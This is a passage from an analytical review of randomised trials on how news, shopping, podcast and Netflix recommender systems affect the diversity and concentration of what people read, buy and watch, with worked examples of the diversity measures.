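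*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) compared this ranking with one in which a personal score counted for 20% and the three old components were reduced to 40%, 20% and 20%. The personal score came from a matrix factorisation model, retrained every three hours on subscribers' clicks from the previous 21 days, using only articles with at least 100 clicks. The trial ran for 34 days from the end of November 2023 and covered about 58,000 subscribers, split at random into two equal groups.

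All the scores run from 0 to 100, and the personal score makes up a fifth of the new total. If an article is 20 points behind another on the old formula, the gap shrinks to 16 points, because the old score now counts for only 80%. To move ahead, the article needs a personal score more than 80 points higher than the other's. An article 25 or more points behind cannot move ahead, whatever its personal score. The personalisation could therefore reorder articles that were already fairly close, but a big story would stay near the top for everyone.

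| Measure | Same ranking for all | 20% personal |
|---|---|---|
| Articles that came into view | about 641,000 | about 563,000 |
| Clicks | about 336,000 | about 339,000 |
| Gini across sections, articles in view | 0.650 | 0.615 |
| Gini across sections, clicks | 0.552 | 0.542 |

Readers with personalised rankings scrolled past about 12% fewer articles and clicked about 1% more often. On these rounded totals, the share of viewed articles they clicked rose from about 52% to 60%. Both rates are surprisingly high for a news feed, and the exclusion of articles that nobody clicked would explain only a small part of that. Holzleitner and colleagues, who excluded those articles, think people found what interested them with less effort, and the extra time these readers spent on each article supports this. But the average reader also saw fewer articles.

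Personalisation spread both the articles readers saw and the articles they clicked more evenly across sections, but the Gini coefficient fell by 0.035 for articles seen and only 0.010 for clicks. In both groups, clicks were more evenly spread than the articles on screen. Readers were apparently already offsetting some of the ranking's unevenness, so a more even ranking changed their clicks less. Holzleitner and colleagues also report that the personalised group's clicks covered a wider set of articles and leaned less towards the most popular ones.

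Matrix factorisation probably reduced popularity bias because the old ranking favoured popular articles so heavily, even though this version learned only from articles with 100 clicks or more. Popularity made up half of the old score and click rate another quarter, so any new component with a fifth of the weight would take most of that fifth from measures of general appeal. Even random scores might have spread readers' attention more widely. A third group with 20% random scores would have shown how much of the effect came from personalisation, but the trial had only two groups.

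Both Gini coefficients pool all the readers in a group. The one for clicks, which Holzleitner and colleagues describe as a sign of how well informed readers are, can therefore fall even when each person's reading becomes less varied. If everyone on a site reads six articles on politics, two on sport and two on culture, each person's HHI is 0.44 and the pooled Gini coefficient across the three sections is 0.27. Suppose a personalised ranking then divides the readers into three equal camps, one for each subject, and each person reads eight articles on their camp's subject and one on each of the others. Each section now gets a third of all reading, so the pooled Gini coefficient drops to 0. But each person's HHI has risen to 0.66, and the mixes of two readers from different camps now overlap by only 30%, down from 100%.

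Nothing suggests that *Aftenposten*'s readers split up like this, and a factor that makes up a fifth of the score probably couldn't cause such a split. But the published figures are consistent with both a split and a slight widening of every reader's range. The newspaper could easily check, since its logs record each subscriber's clicks.

Three of the six researchers work for Schibsted, the media group that owns *Aftenposten*, and the company kept the personalised ranking after the trial. It does not share the underlying data, so outsiders can't calculate other measures. Holzleitner and colleagues analysed only the articles that the software placed, not those that editors placed by hand, and only phone readers who had subscribed for at least two months.

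### How both trials can be right

The trials could disagree simply because they used different measures. The German researchers measured within-reader diversity, while the Norwegian researchers measured how evenly all readers' clicks were spread across sections. The example of the three camps shows that one can get worse while the other improves, and neither team reported the other's measure. But other differences between the trials might have produced opposite results even if both teams had used the same measure.

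The German algorithm was compared with an editor, who presumably chose a fourth article partly to go with the three above it. The personalised ranking in Norway was compared with a formula that mostly favoured popular articles. An algorithm can much more easily offer more variety than a popularity formula than more variety than an editor who is trying to present the day's news.

The algorithms also differ, though they share a history. According to Holzleitner and colleagues' review of earlier live tests, Google's engineers used a collaborative filter for Google News in 2007. It drew 38% more clicks than a list of recent popular stories, but it was slow to pick up new articles, and popularity bias made it recommend entertainment news to people who had never read any. The engineers' 2010 method, which relies on each reader's own history, was meant to correct this. Combining it with the collaborative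 filter raised clicks on the recommendations by another 30%, but did not raise clicks on the Google News homepage as a whole.

The German site adopted that 2010 method, whose designers wanted to stop readers getting subjects they had never chosen, so it is hardly surprising that it narrowed what people clicked on. *Aftenposten* used matrix factorisation, which can suggest an article because people with similar clicks opened it, whatever its subject. The entertainment news example also shows how a collaborative filter can make one person's reading more varied by recommending the same celebrity stories to everyone.

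The share of the page that the algorithm controls matters too. In the German trial, it had complete control of one slot, which it filled from the category it predicted the reader would click on most. At *Aftenposten*, the personal score had a small influence on most of the page. A reader who preferred sport would see sports articles a few places higher than other readers did, among articles chosen for being new or popular. Personalisation was limited in both trials, but only the German design guaranteed a place for a reader's favourite subject.

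Neither team measured overlap between readers, but the designs suggest that personalisation reduced it. In both trials, everyone in the comparison group saw articles in the same order at a given moment, while personalisation gave different people different articles. Readers' pages must therefore have become less alike, if only slightly. Sunstein wanted citizens to have experiences in common, so he would see this as a loss even if every reader's own range had grown.

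### Other live tests

Most of the earlier tests that Holzleitner and colleagues review measured only clicks. At *Forbes.com*, researchers compared 20 models over five months in 2011 and 2012 and found a simple ranking by recent popularity hard to beat. The best model, which combined collaborative filtering with the words in the articles, raised the share of recommendations that people clicked from about 1% to 1.4%. It is unknown whether the model changed the range of what they read.

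Two of the tests measured variety, and it increased in both. In 2018 researchers ran a month-long trial in a commercial news app with a system that learns by trial and error and deliberately recommends some articles whose appeal is uncertain. People clicked more often and read more diverse articles than with the comparison systems. In 2019 a Dutch financial newspaper tested two versions of a content-based filter on about 1,100 readers for ten days. The version that gave more weight to recent articles produced more varied recommendations without becoming less accurate. Both trials compared recommenders only with other recommenders, so they show that designers can make personalisation more or less varied, but not whether an editor would have given readers more variety.

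In a smaller experiment on political variety, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024, *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*) recruited 102 Americans online in late 2021 and had them vote political articles up or down while a content-based filter adjusted to them. Half of them also got sliders to change the topics and political leanings that the system had inferred. Both groups steered the filter towards a less politically diverse selection, though the sliders made people more aware of it. The participants were paid volunteers judging articles from a stored collection, and all of them used a personalised system, so the experiment is better evidence of how people train a filter than of what a newspaper's readers would do.

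Researchers without a newspaper of their own may soon be able to run more realistic trials. A platform called POPROX sends a daily newsletter of Associated Press articles to people who have agreed to take part in research, and researchers can personalise the newsletter in different ways.

### AI answers at *The Washington Post*

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial at *The Washington Post* of a search page on which a language model writes a short answer to the reader's question and cites up to five of the newspaper's articles. The system looks for articles that match the question, not for similar readers, so the trial is no evidence for or against collaborative filtering. It is still useful for comparison because Lee and colleagues measured within-reader diversity, overlap and concentration in the same trial, which neither of the homepage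 trials did.

The newspaper ran the test from 1 October to 7 November 2024. Software put each of the 37,561 readers in one of two groups when they first used the site's search. One group of 10,922 got the AI answer above the ordinary search results, and the other 26,639 got the ordinary results alone. A statistical model divided the archive into 58 topics. Lee and colleagues counted both the articles that readers opened and the AI answers that appeared on their screens.

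They measured variety by the "effective number of topics", which is Shannon entropy converted to a count. Someone who divides their reading equally among four topics has an effective number of 4. If 70% goes to one topic and 10% to each of the other three, the number is about 2.6. They measured overlap by the cosine between two readers' mixes of topics, where 1 means the same proportions and 0 means no topic in common.

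| Measure | Ordinary search | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of topics, per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Effective number of topics, all readers together | 44.4 | 46.4 |
| Share of all reading on the ten most popular topics | 41.1% | 36.7% |
| Average similarity between two readers | 0.026 | 0.068 |

With AI answers, people covered more topics and had more in common, while the readership's attention as a whole became less concentrated. These results are compatible. Suppose one person reads an article about politics and another reads one about sport, so they share nothing and the pooled HHI is 0.5. If each then also gets an answer that draws equally on politics, sport, culture and science, each person covers four topics, half of their mix is the same, and the pooled HHI falls to 0.31. Overlap and concentration rise together only when the material people share is narrow.

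Lee and colleagues defined shared information as the 14 topics that reached the most readers. People with AI answers consumed 69% more of it, and the answers themselves accounted for 98% of the increase. If we count only the articles that people opened, slightly fewer readers reached a shared topic in the group with answers (35.1%) than in the group without (36.9%). The variety within one person's reading didn't differ significantly between the groups either. However, people with AI answers opened articles on less popular topics, both individually and as a group, and the group's article reading as a whole was less concentrated.

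The strength of the trial's evidence therefore depends on how much reading a displayed answer represents. Lee and colleagues counted each answer as one article. By that count, answers made up 42% of what the answer group consumed, but they contained only about 6% of the words. When the researchers counted an answer as half an article, the results went in the same direction, but the increases in shared information were smaller. The researchers don't know how much of each answer people read, but people spent 58% more time on search pages, so they probably read some of it.

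Some of the increase in overlap arises because more readers with AI answers had something to compare. The average covers every possible pair of readers, and a pair counts as 0 if either reader opened no article and saw no answer. About 89% of readers with AI answers had at least one article or answer on record, against about 60% of those with ordinary search. Without the empty pairs, average similarity is about 0.07 with ordinary search and 0.09 with AI answers. That is an increase of roughly a fifth, whereas the published averages more than double.

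The figures for variety per reader have a similar weakness. They cover only people with at least two articles or answers, which is 30% of one group and 61% of the other. Randomisation made the original groups comparable, but not necessarily these subsets, because people who were counted only because of an answer may differ from those who opened two articles on their own. The gain also shrank when Lee and colleagues reran the topic model and got 72 topics. The difference in the effective number of topics per reader fell from 0.97 to 0.32, though its direction was the same in every check they ran.

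*The Washington Post* designed and ran the test, but no member of the research team works for the newspaper. It could review the manuscript only for proprietary information. It is unclear why the articles that people opened from the answers' citations were on less popular topics than the other articles they opened. Lee and colleagues found no sign that people with AI answers had asked about less popular topics, or that the answers cited less popular articles than the ordinary results offered.

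## Randomised trials in online shops and streaming services

The newspaper trials in Germany and Norway each measured one kind of diversity. Trials at a Canadian shopping site and at Spotify measured both the variety of each person's choices and the concentration of everyone's choices. In the shop, recommendations concentrated sales, while individual customers bought a slightly wider range, if their range changed at all. On Spotify, personalised recommendations narrowed what each listener played but spread overall listening across more podcasts. Much of the difference between the two trials comes from what each recommender replaced. Two later studies at Netflix suggest that the quality of the algorithm also matters.

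### A shop with and without recommendations

Lee and Hosanagar's *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (2017, final version 2019) tests on real customers whether collaborative filtering concentrates a shop's sales, as Hosanagar's earlier simulation with Fleder had predicted. The trial ran for two weeks in August 2013 on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers, and covered 1,138,238 visitors and 82,290 products, from groceries to jewellery.

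Software assigned about 10% of visitors to each of two groups that saw recommendations and showed the rest none. Beside the product a customer was looking at, one group saw products that people who viewed it had also viewed, while the other saw products that people who bought it had also bought. Someone looking at a camera might see other cameras in the first group and memory cards in the second.

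Both panels used item-based collaborative filtering. The filter calculated how similar any two products were from 60 days of views or purchases across the whole site, and recalculated this every three days. It also used each customer's own history, but about half of the visitors were new to the site and had none, so all newcomers who opened the same page saw the same suggestions.

Lee and Hosanagar measured concentration by sorting sales into narrow subcategories, such as speakers or desktop computers, and calculating the Gini coefficient across them. The fifth row of the table is a simple average of the figures for the shop's 16 departments.

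| Measure | No recommendations | Based on views | Based on purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 876,301 | 124,770 | 137,167 |
| Purchases per 100 visitors | 3.58 | 3.76 | 3.77 |
| Change in products viewed | – | +11% | +0.5% |
| Change in purchases per buyer | – | +0.8% | +5% |
| Gini coefficient of sales, average of departments | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Departments with significantly more concentrated sales | – | 4 | 7 |

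With all departments pooled, both recommenders made sales more concentrated, and the one based on purchases had the larger effect. No department's sales became significantly less concentrated under either system. When the researchers counted individual products instead of subcategories, sales became significantly more concentrated in all 16 departments.

Differences in group size may explain part of the gap between the departmental averages. In a smaller group, more subcategories have no sales by chance, which raises the Gini coefficient even if the recommender has no effect. Lee and Hosanagar corrected for this in the pooled comparison by repeatedly drawing random samples from the large group without recommendations. They also got similar results with groups of equal size. They do not say whether the departmental figures include the correction, so the pooled result is safer to rely on.

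### Did individual customers explore more?

The gain in individual variety, which other researchers often cite, is much less certain. Lee and Hosanagar calculated each customer's Gini coefficient across every subcategory in the shop, including those where the customer had bought nothing, so the coefficient falls when a customer buys from a new one. This makes the numbers very hard to interpret, because the shop has 963 subcategories at this level. Someone who buys from only one has a coefficient of 0.9990, and someone who buys equally from two has 0.9979.

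The average for purchases was about 0.998 in all three groups, as one would expect if a typical buyer bought from one or two subcategories. The groups differed by less than a tenth of a subcategory per buyer. Variety was slightly higher with recommendations. Lee and Hosanagar describe the differences as not statistically significant, although their chart marks one of the purchase comparisons as significant at the 5% level.

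With the purchase-based system, individual purchases became more varied in the baby goods and grocery departments and less varied in toys. The trial had little chance of detecting a change, because most buyers bought only one item in the two weeks and a single item cannot show variety.

The better evidence for exploration comes from the links between subcategories. Lee and Hosanagar drew a network in which two subcategories are linked if at least one customer bought from both. The five best-connected subcategories averaged 36 links without recommendations and 52 with purchase-based recommendations. Customers were combining things they would otherwise not have bought together, and extra buying probably explains little of this, since purchases per buyer rose by only 5%.

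People explored, but the filter steered them towards the same kinds of product. The most popular subcategory's share of sales rose from 2.2% to 5.6%, and the top five's share rose from 10.0% to 14.5%. With purchase-based recommendations, comedy was the top film genre, and its share was 11 percentage points higher than that of action, the top genre without them. Only 993 people in the trial bought a film, so the film figure is uncertain, but it fits the wider pattern.

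Less popular products did not lose sales in absolute terms. If a niche product goes from 10 sales to 11 and a popular one from 100 to 120, both sell more, but the niche product's share of their combined sales drops from 9.1% to 8.4%. Lee and Hosanagar found roughly this pattern across the shop. A small producer whose income depends on the number of units sold would be better off with the recommender, while one who needs to be noticed among competitors might be worse off.

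### Podcasts for people who had never played one

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports the Spotify trial, which ran for two weeks in April and May 2019 with 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries. None had ever played or followed a podcast on the service. All saw a row of ten podcasts called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home page.

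For about half of the subscribers, a neural network chose the ten podcasts by predicting which ones each person would follow, given the music they played and their age, gender and country. Like collaborative filtering, this method is based on the idea that people with similar tastes will like similar things, but it uses their musical tastes because these subscribers had no podcast history. The other half saw the ten podcasts most popular among people of their gender, age group and country, so French women aged 25 to 29, for example, would all have seen the same list.

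| Measure | Popular podcasts | Personalised podcasts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcasts streamed per subscriber | 0.077 | 0.099 | +28.9% |
| Entropy of categories, per listener | 0.62 | 0.55 | −11.5% |
| Dissimilarity between listeners | 0.710 | 0.753 | +6.0% |
| Gini coefficient across the top 1,000 podcasts | 0.692 | 0.642 | −0.050 |

Personalisation increased podcast listening by nearly a third, but from a very low level. The increase came from the 36% more people who tried a podcast than with a list of popular podcasts. Holtz and colleagues estimate that people who would have listened in either case streamed slightly fewer podcasts with personalisation.

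The researchers measured within-person variety as Shannon entropy across Spotify's 13 podcast categories, such as comedy and true crime. The averages correspond to about 1.9 equally used categories with the popular list and 1.7 with the personalised one. One of the paper's tables gives this difference a plus sign, which would mean a gain in variety. The sign is almost certainly a mistake, because a fall in entropy from 0.620 to 0.549 matches the reported 11.5%, and the researchers' other estimates also show a fall.

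One reason to be careful with this figure is that, like the figures for variety at *The Washington Post*, it covers only people who used the service enough to be counted, here those who played at least one podcast. The personalised list drew in extra people who may have been trying out a single show. Including everyone does not solve the problem, because a person who plays nothing has an entropy of 0. The personalised group's average then comes out 21% higher merely because fewer people played nothing.

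To get round this, Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have listened whichever list they saw. These listeners' entropy also fell, by 0.070. The estimate relies on the strong assumption that age, gender and length of membership are enough to identify such people.

The second reason is that podcast makers choose their own category tags, and Spotify's researchers split each stream equally among a show's tags. Somebody who plays only one show has an entropy of 0.69 if it is tagged as both comedy and stories, but 0 if it is tagged only as comedy. The personalised list may therefore have lowered entropy partly by suggesting shows with fewer tags. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from a real narrowing, although they think a show with fewer tags usually does cover a narrower range of topics.

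The 6% rise that the paper's abstract calls "aggregate diversity" is a measure of how different listeners are from one another. It compares each person's mix of categories with the average mix of all $n$ listeners:

$$\text{dissimilarity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\left[1 - \cos(\Gamma_j, \bar\Gamma)\right]^2$$

Here $\Gamma_j$ lists the share of person $j$'s listening in each category, and $\bar\Gamma$ is the average of these lists. If one person plays only comedy and another only news, the average is half of each. The cosine between either person and the average is 0.71, so the dissimilarity is 0.29², or 0.09. If both people divide their listening equally between comedy and news, the dissimilarity is 0. A rise in dissimilarity means that people's listening overlaps less, but it does not necessarily mean that total listening on the platform is more spread out across categories.

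Concentration fell in this case. According to an appendix, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.692 to 0.642 across the 1,000 most played podcasts, and from 0.588 to 0.450 across the 200 podcasts that people most often chose to follow. So on Spotify, personalisation reduced overlap between listeners and platform-wide concentration, and probably reduced the variety within each person's listening.

### What the recommenders replaced

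Compared with no recommendations, even a fairly good collaborative filter can concentrate choices, because it sends people to products that others have already found. Compared with a popularity list, almost any personalised system will spread choices, because the list sends everyone to the same few items. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, the plain filter had both effects. The same filter would therefore appear to hurt niche products in a trial designed like the shop's and help them in one designed like Spotify's.

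The effect of recommendations on individual variety also depends on what the comparison group sees. Shoppers without recommendations see only what they look for, so a panel of suggestions will almost certainly add something. In Spotify's trial, the comparison group already saw a list of ten popular podcasts, which was likely to include some news, comedy and true crime. The personalised list replaced that mixture with ten shows closer to each user's taste.

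Holtz and colleagues suggest some other reasons for the difference. One is that they looked at categories of content, while Lee and Hosanagar measured how sales were distributed. This can't be the whole explanation, because the appendix to the Holtz paper uses the same kind of measure as the shop trial, a Gini coefficient of how consumption is distributed, and still gives the opposite result.

The difference between the algorithms is a more convincing reason. The shop's filter started from the product on the page and used nothing else for newcomers, so many people received identical recommendations. Spotify's network started from the person's music, on which it had a great deal of data. The settings also differed. Shoppers could see a new panel on every product page for two weeks, whereas the row of podcasts disappeared once a subscriber had played or followed anything, so Spotify's trial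 mostly tested which podcast people chose first.

Simulations, including that of Barlacchi and colleagues, more often show the shop's pattern. The effect also depends on the kind of product. In simulations for *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), the same recommenders changed individual variety only mildly in Amazon shopping but increased it sharply in music listening on Last.fm.

### Ten years of algorithms at Netflix

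Neither trial can show whether a better algorithm would have changed the result. Netflix has data on this, because it used matrix factorisation around 2015 and later moved to methods that learn from the order in which people watch things. Its recommendations also have a large influence on what people choose, accounting for about 80% of viewing on the service.

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated what would happen if Netflix went back to simpler rules. This was not a trial of those rules. The researchers built a statistical model of how people choose, fitted it to 35 days of viewing by about two million American users in early 2025, and then simulated the alternatives. In slightly simplified form, the probability that user $i$ watches title $j$ on a given day is

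$$\Pr(i \text{ watches } j) = \frac{e^{m_{ij} + r_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_k e^{m_{ik} + r_{ik}}}$$

The term $m_{ij}$ measures how well the title matches the user's tastes, which the model infers from everything the user has watched so far. The term $r_{ij}$ is a bonus for titles in the recommended part of the home page and is 0 otherwise. The 1 in the denominator stands for watching nothing.

Suppose there are only two titles, a drama with a weight ($e^{m}$) of 0.2 and a documentary with a weight of 0.1, and watching nothing has a weight of 1. Without a recommendation, the user watches the drama with probability 0.2/1.3, or 15%, and the documentary with probability 0.1/1.3, or 8%. If a recommendation triples the documentary's weight to 0.3, its probability rises to 0.3/1.5, or 20%, and the drama's falls to 13%. Most of the documentary's gain comes from days when the user would have watched nothing,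 and a little comes from the drama. By changing which titles receive the increase in weight, the researchers could calculate how any recommender would affect total viewing and its distribution across titles.

| If Netflix switched to | Engagement | HHI of titles watched | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random recommendations | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
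| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

According to the model, people are more likely to watch something on a given day with the present system than with any of the alternatives. Their viewing is also far less concentrated than it would be with a popularity list or matrix factorisation. It is nearly as diverse as it would be with random recommendations, perhaps because people shown random titles look for the hits themselves.

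The two measures of concentration seem to disagree because they react to different parts of the catalogue. If people watch only ten of 1,000 titles, equally often, the HHI is 0.10 and the Gini coefficient is 0.990. If they watch only seven, equally often, the HHI rises 43%, to 0.143, while the Gini coefficient barely moves, to 0.993. The HHI depends almost entirely on the most-watched titles, whereas the Gini coefficient mainly reflects how little viewing most of Netflix's roughly 7,000 American titles get under any system.

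The researchers also asked why people are so much more likely to watch a title Netflix recommends to them than average users are to watch it without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference exists because those people were more likely to watch it anyway. Another 7% comes from the boost a recommendation gives any title with any viewer. The remaining 42% arises because Netflix picks people whom the recommendation is especially likely to sway. This last effect, which the researchers call targeting, was strongest for moderately popular titles. Hits appeal to nearly everyone without much targeting, and the most obscure titles may appeal to too few people for the system to find them.

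### How far to trust the estimate

Netflix tested the model in an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, it gave some kinds of title, such as films or unscripted shows, more space on the home page and others less. The researchers compared where the model predicted the displaced viewing would go with where it went. The correlation was 0.86, which is high for a model of what people choose to watch.

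However, the experiment changed the home page by about as much as Netflix's routine tests do. Replacing the entire recommender with a popularity list is a much bigger change, and the model could be wrong about it even if it is right about small changes. The model also gives each recommended title the same bonus for every user, though some people may trust recommendations more than others. If Netflix's suggestions became much worse, people would probably start to ignore them, so the researchers think engagement would fall by more than the table shows.

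The comparison used a plain, untuned version of matrix factorisation, not the one Netflix used. Careful engineering could probably have reduced the gap. The 37.5% figure is therefore evidence that an off-the-shelf collaborative filter concentrates viewing, which agrees with the shop trial, but weaker evidence about what a carefully built one would do.

Five of the six researchers worked for Netflix and had a financial stake in it. The sixth, Guy Aridor, who had earlier written the simulation of items arranged in a circle, was a paid contractor. This does not make the figures wrong, but the finding that the current system beats its predecessor on both engagement and diversity suits the company, and its researchers chose the comparisons.

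### Sixty days of improvements

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up randomised trial, which does not depend on a model of choice. The trial covered 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers for 60 days between February and April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood on the first day. The other got every improvement Netflix released during the period, including changes to the model's structure, its training data and the weight it gave to plays and thumbs-up ratings. None of the changes was designed to promote titles of a particular popularity.

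The researchers called the most played 5% of titles "superstars", the least played half the "long tail" and the 45% in between the "middle tail". The improved recommender moved recommendations away from superstars, almost entirely towards the middle tail. Viewing shifted the same way, but by less than one percentage point of plays, and the long tail's share hardly changed.

| Measure | Effect of the improvements |
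|---|---|
| HHI of recommendations | −5.7% |
| HHI of plays | −1.2% |
| Distinct titles played per subscriber | +1.2% |
| Total plays | +0.62% |
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |

As at *Aftenposten*, exposure changed much more than consumption. People can search for a hit that has moved down the page, and many plays are later episodes of a series they had already started.

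The effects are small, but they come from two months of routine work on a system that engineers had been refining for two decades. The researchers estimate that the extra days of viewing are worth about a twentieth of what Netflix would lose by going back to matrix factorisation. The total over ten years could be considerable if each year's improvements moved viewing in the same direction, but the trial can't establish that they did.

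The count of distinct titles is the closest either Netflix study comes to measuring individual variety. It rose faster than total plays, so subscribers did not merely watch more of the same series. But someone who follows three Scandinavian crime dramas instead of two has added a title without leaving the genre. The trial therefore provides good evidence about concentration across the platform but little about whether anyone's tastes broadened.

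Subscribers also seem to have liked the extra titles about as much as the others. They watched 1.3% more titles for at least 30 minutes (or to the end, if shorter) and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. Both figures fell slightly as a share of all the titles they started. The researchers think this is because people who watch more eventually reach titles they care about less.

### Why better inference weakens popularity bias

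Aridor, Chou and colleagues explain the shift with a small model of three titles: a superstar, a middle-tail title and a long-tail title. Each title has a general appeal, which is the same for everyone, and a personal appeal, which varies from viewer to viewer. The recommender tries to identify each viewer's favourite. When it isn't confident enough, it recommends the superstar, because that is the safest guess for a viewer it knows little about.

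A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose the superstar's general appeal is 1 point higher than the middle-tail title's, but a certain viewer has a personal liking for the middle-tail title worth 2 points, and so would be happier with it. The recommender has only hints of that liking from past behaviour, so it discounts them. If it counts 40% of the apparent liking, it credits the middle-tail title with 0.8 points, which is less than the superstar's lead, and recommends the superstar. A better algorithm that can justify counting 60% from the same data credits the middle-tail title with 1.2 points and recommends it.

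The long-tail title is less likely to be recommended. Suppose its general appeal is 3 points below the superstar's, but a rare enthusiast's personal taste adds 4. Because the title has very few past viewers to learn from, the old algorithm counts 10% of that taste and the new one 20%, adding 0.4 and 0.8 points. Neither closes the 3-point gap, so both algorithms recommend the superstar to the enthusiast.

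In the researchers' notation, $p_M$ is the share of viewers whose favourite is the middle-tail title and $q_M$ is the probability that the recommender recognises them, with $p_L$ and $q_L$ for the long tail and $p_S$ for the superstar. The shares of recommendations are then

$$f_M = p_M q_M, \qquad f_L = p_L q_L, \qquad f_S = p_S + p_M(1-q_M) + p_L(1-q_L)$$

Suppose half of all viewers prefer the superstar, 40% the middle-tail title and 10% the long-tail one. If the recommender recognises half of the second group ($q_M = 0.5$) and a tenth of the third ($q_L = 0.10$), and shows everyone else the superstar, the superstar gets 79% of recommendations. If better inference raises $q_M$ to 0.6 and $q_L$ to 0.12, the superstar's share drops to 75%, the middle-tail title's rises from 20% to 24%, and the long-tail title's stays at about 1%. The HHI of recommendations falls by 7%. Total viewing also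 rises, because some people who prefer the middle-tail title would have watched nothing if the page had offered them only the superstar.

The trial's results are consistent with the model but do not prove it. The researchers assume that improvements help the system most in recognising fans of the middle tail, and the shift in recommendations follows almost directly from that assumption. They support it with a separate calculation and other researchers' work on popularity bias, but they did not measure how well the recommender recognised users' favourites. The 60 days of changes also included new rankers for particular parts of the service and a different weighting of users' actions, which may account for some of the effect.

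The researchers say the result holds only if the service already matches hits to their audiences well and the middle titles have enough viewers to provide useful data. Netflix meets both conditions. A small shop might not, and nor might a news site, because of the cold start problem. All of the researchers were Netflix employees during the project. The older recommender used for comparison was also very capable, so the trial does not show whether Netflix's recommendations concentrate viewing compared with having no recommendations.

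Still, the Netflix results and the shop trial are consistent if popularity bias results partly from weak inference. The shop used a method published in 2001, with default settings, and it concentrated sales. In Netflix's simulation, returning to matrix factorisation concentrated viewing, while its newer systems spread it more widely.

A recommender can spread viewing or listening across more of a platform's catalogue without giving each person more variety. Godinot and Tarissan's music recommender generally gave less varied lists as it became more accurate. A system that accurately predicts which moderately popular crime drama each person will like could reduce concentration across the catalogue while showing every viewer only crime dramas. Something similar seems to have happened with podcasts on Spotify, where the model already had data on each person's music listening.

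### Effects that outlast or escape a trial

All these trials excluded part of the feedback loop. Spotify calculated its podcast lists before the trial began and never updated them. The shop updated its filter with new purchases every three days, but only about a fifth of visitors saw recommendations, so most of the new data came from people choosing without them. When a shop shows recommendations to everyone, their influence enters the data much faster.

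People in different groups can also affect one another. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that people in a comparison group still live among people who follow recommendations, and may buy or watch what they talk about. Random assignment does not prevent this influence, which would usually make the two groups look more alike than if one really lived without the recommender. Trials may therefore underestimate the recommender's effect.

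On Spotify, the effects shrank quickly after the two-week trial and in some cases disappeared. Holtz and colleagues found slightly narrower listening outside the home page during the trial and thought recommendations might be changing people's tastes, but they found no sign of a lasting change in their later data. Spotify launched the personalised list for all users in late May, so both groups then had it.

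Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found longer-term effects on a major short-video platform, though they were not studying diversity. For a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted clips in which celebrities urged people to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% among the people who got the boost, and their overall use was still higher several weeks after the campaign ended. The researchers' explanation is that the clips revealed an interest in celebrities that the recommender had seldom tested, and that it learned from people's responses and kept recommending related videos.

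If that explanation is right, a brief period of unfamiliar recommendations can permanently change what a system offers someone, and a trial with fixed lists would not detect that change. In the Netflix trial, the recommender kept changing for 60 days, and the gains in viewing held steady or grew from week to week. Aridor, Chou and colleagues report weekly figures only for viewing, so it is unknown whether the spread of plays across titles was still widening when the trial ended.

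## Political range of news reached through search, social feeds and video

Studies of political range score outlets or articles by the politics of the people who read or share them. The trials on newspaper sites, in shops and on streaming services could not show political range, because someone can read about tax, immigration and schools every day and get only one side's account of all three.

Most of this evidence comes from search engines, social networks and YouTube, so it tests collaborative filtering only in part. A search engine starts from the words a person types. A social feed traditionally starts from posts by a person's friends and followed accounts, and puts those most likely to get a response at the top. On Facebook in 2014, the order depended partly on how much people interacted with particular friends and how often they clicked on links to particular websites (Bakshy, Messing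 and Adamic, 2015, *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*). In a feed like that, an article can reach a reader only if a friend or followed account posts it. YouTube is closer to textbook collaborative filtering, because it can suggest videos that strangers with similar histories have watched.

### Fifty thousand browsing histories

Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, used browsing records from people who had installed a Microsoft add-on for Internet Explorer and agreed to share their data. The main analysis covers only the 50,383 of 1.2 million American users who read at least ten substantive news articles and two opinion pieces between March and May 2013.

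The researchers gave each of 100 news outlets a "conservative share", which is the estimated fraction of its readers who had voted Republican in the last presidential election. They inferred it from how an outlet's popularity varied between Republican and Democratic counties. It was 0.31 for *The New York Times*, 0.47 for *USA Today* and 0.59 for Fox News. A reader's position is the typical conservative share of the outlets he or she reads. The distance between readers, which the researchers call segregation, is

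$$\sqrt{E\left[(\mu_i-\mu_j)^2\right]} = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the positions of two randomly chosen readers and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all readers' positions. For opinion pieces that people reached through a search engine, $\sigma$ was 0.14, so the distance was 0.20.

| Route to the article | Distance between readers, news | Distance between readers, opinion | Share of news reading | Share of opinion reading |
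|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Straight to the outlet's site | 0.11 | 0.13 | 79% | 67% |
| Social networks and web e-mail | 0.12 | 0.17 | 6% | 10% |
| Search engines | 0.12 | 0.20 | 14% | 23% |

Readers were further apart politically when they arrived through search or social networks. The gap is tiny for ordinary news but substantial for opinion. A distance of 0.20 is about the same as the distance between CNN and the conservative *National Review*.

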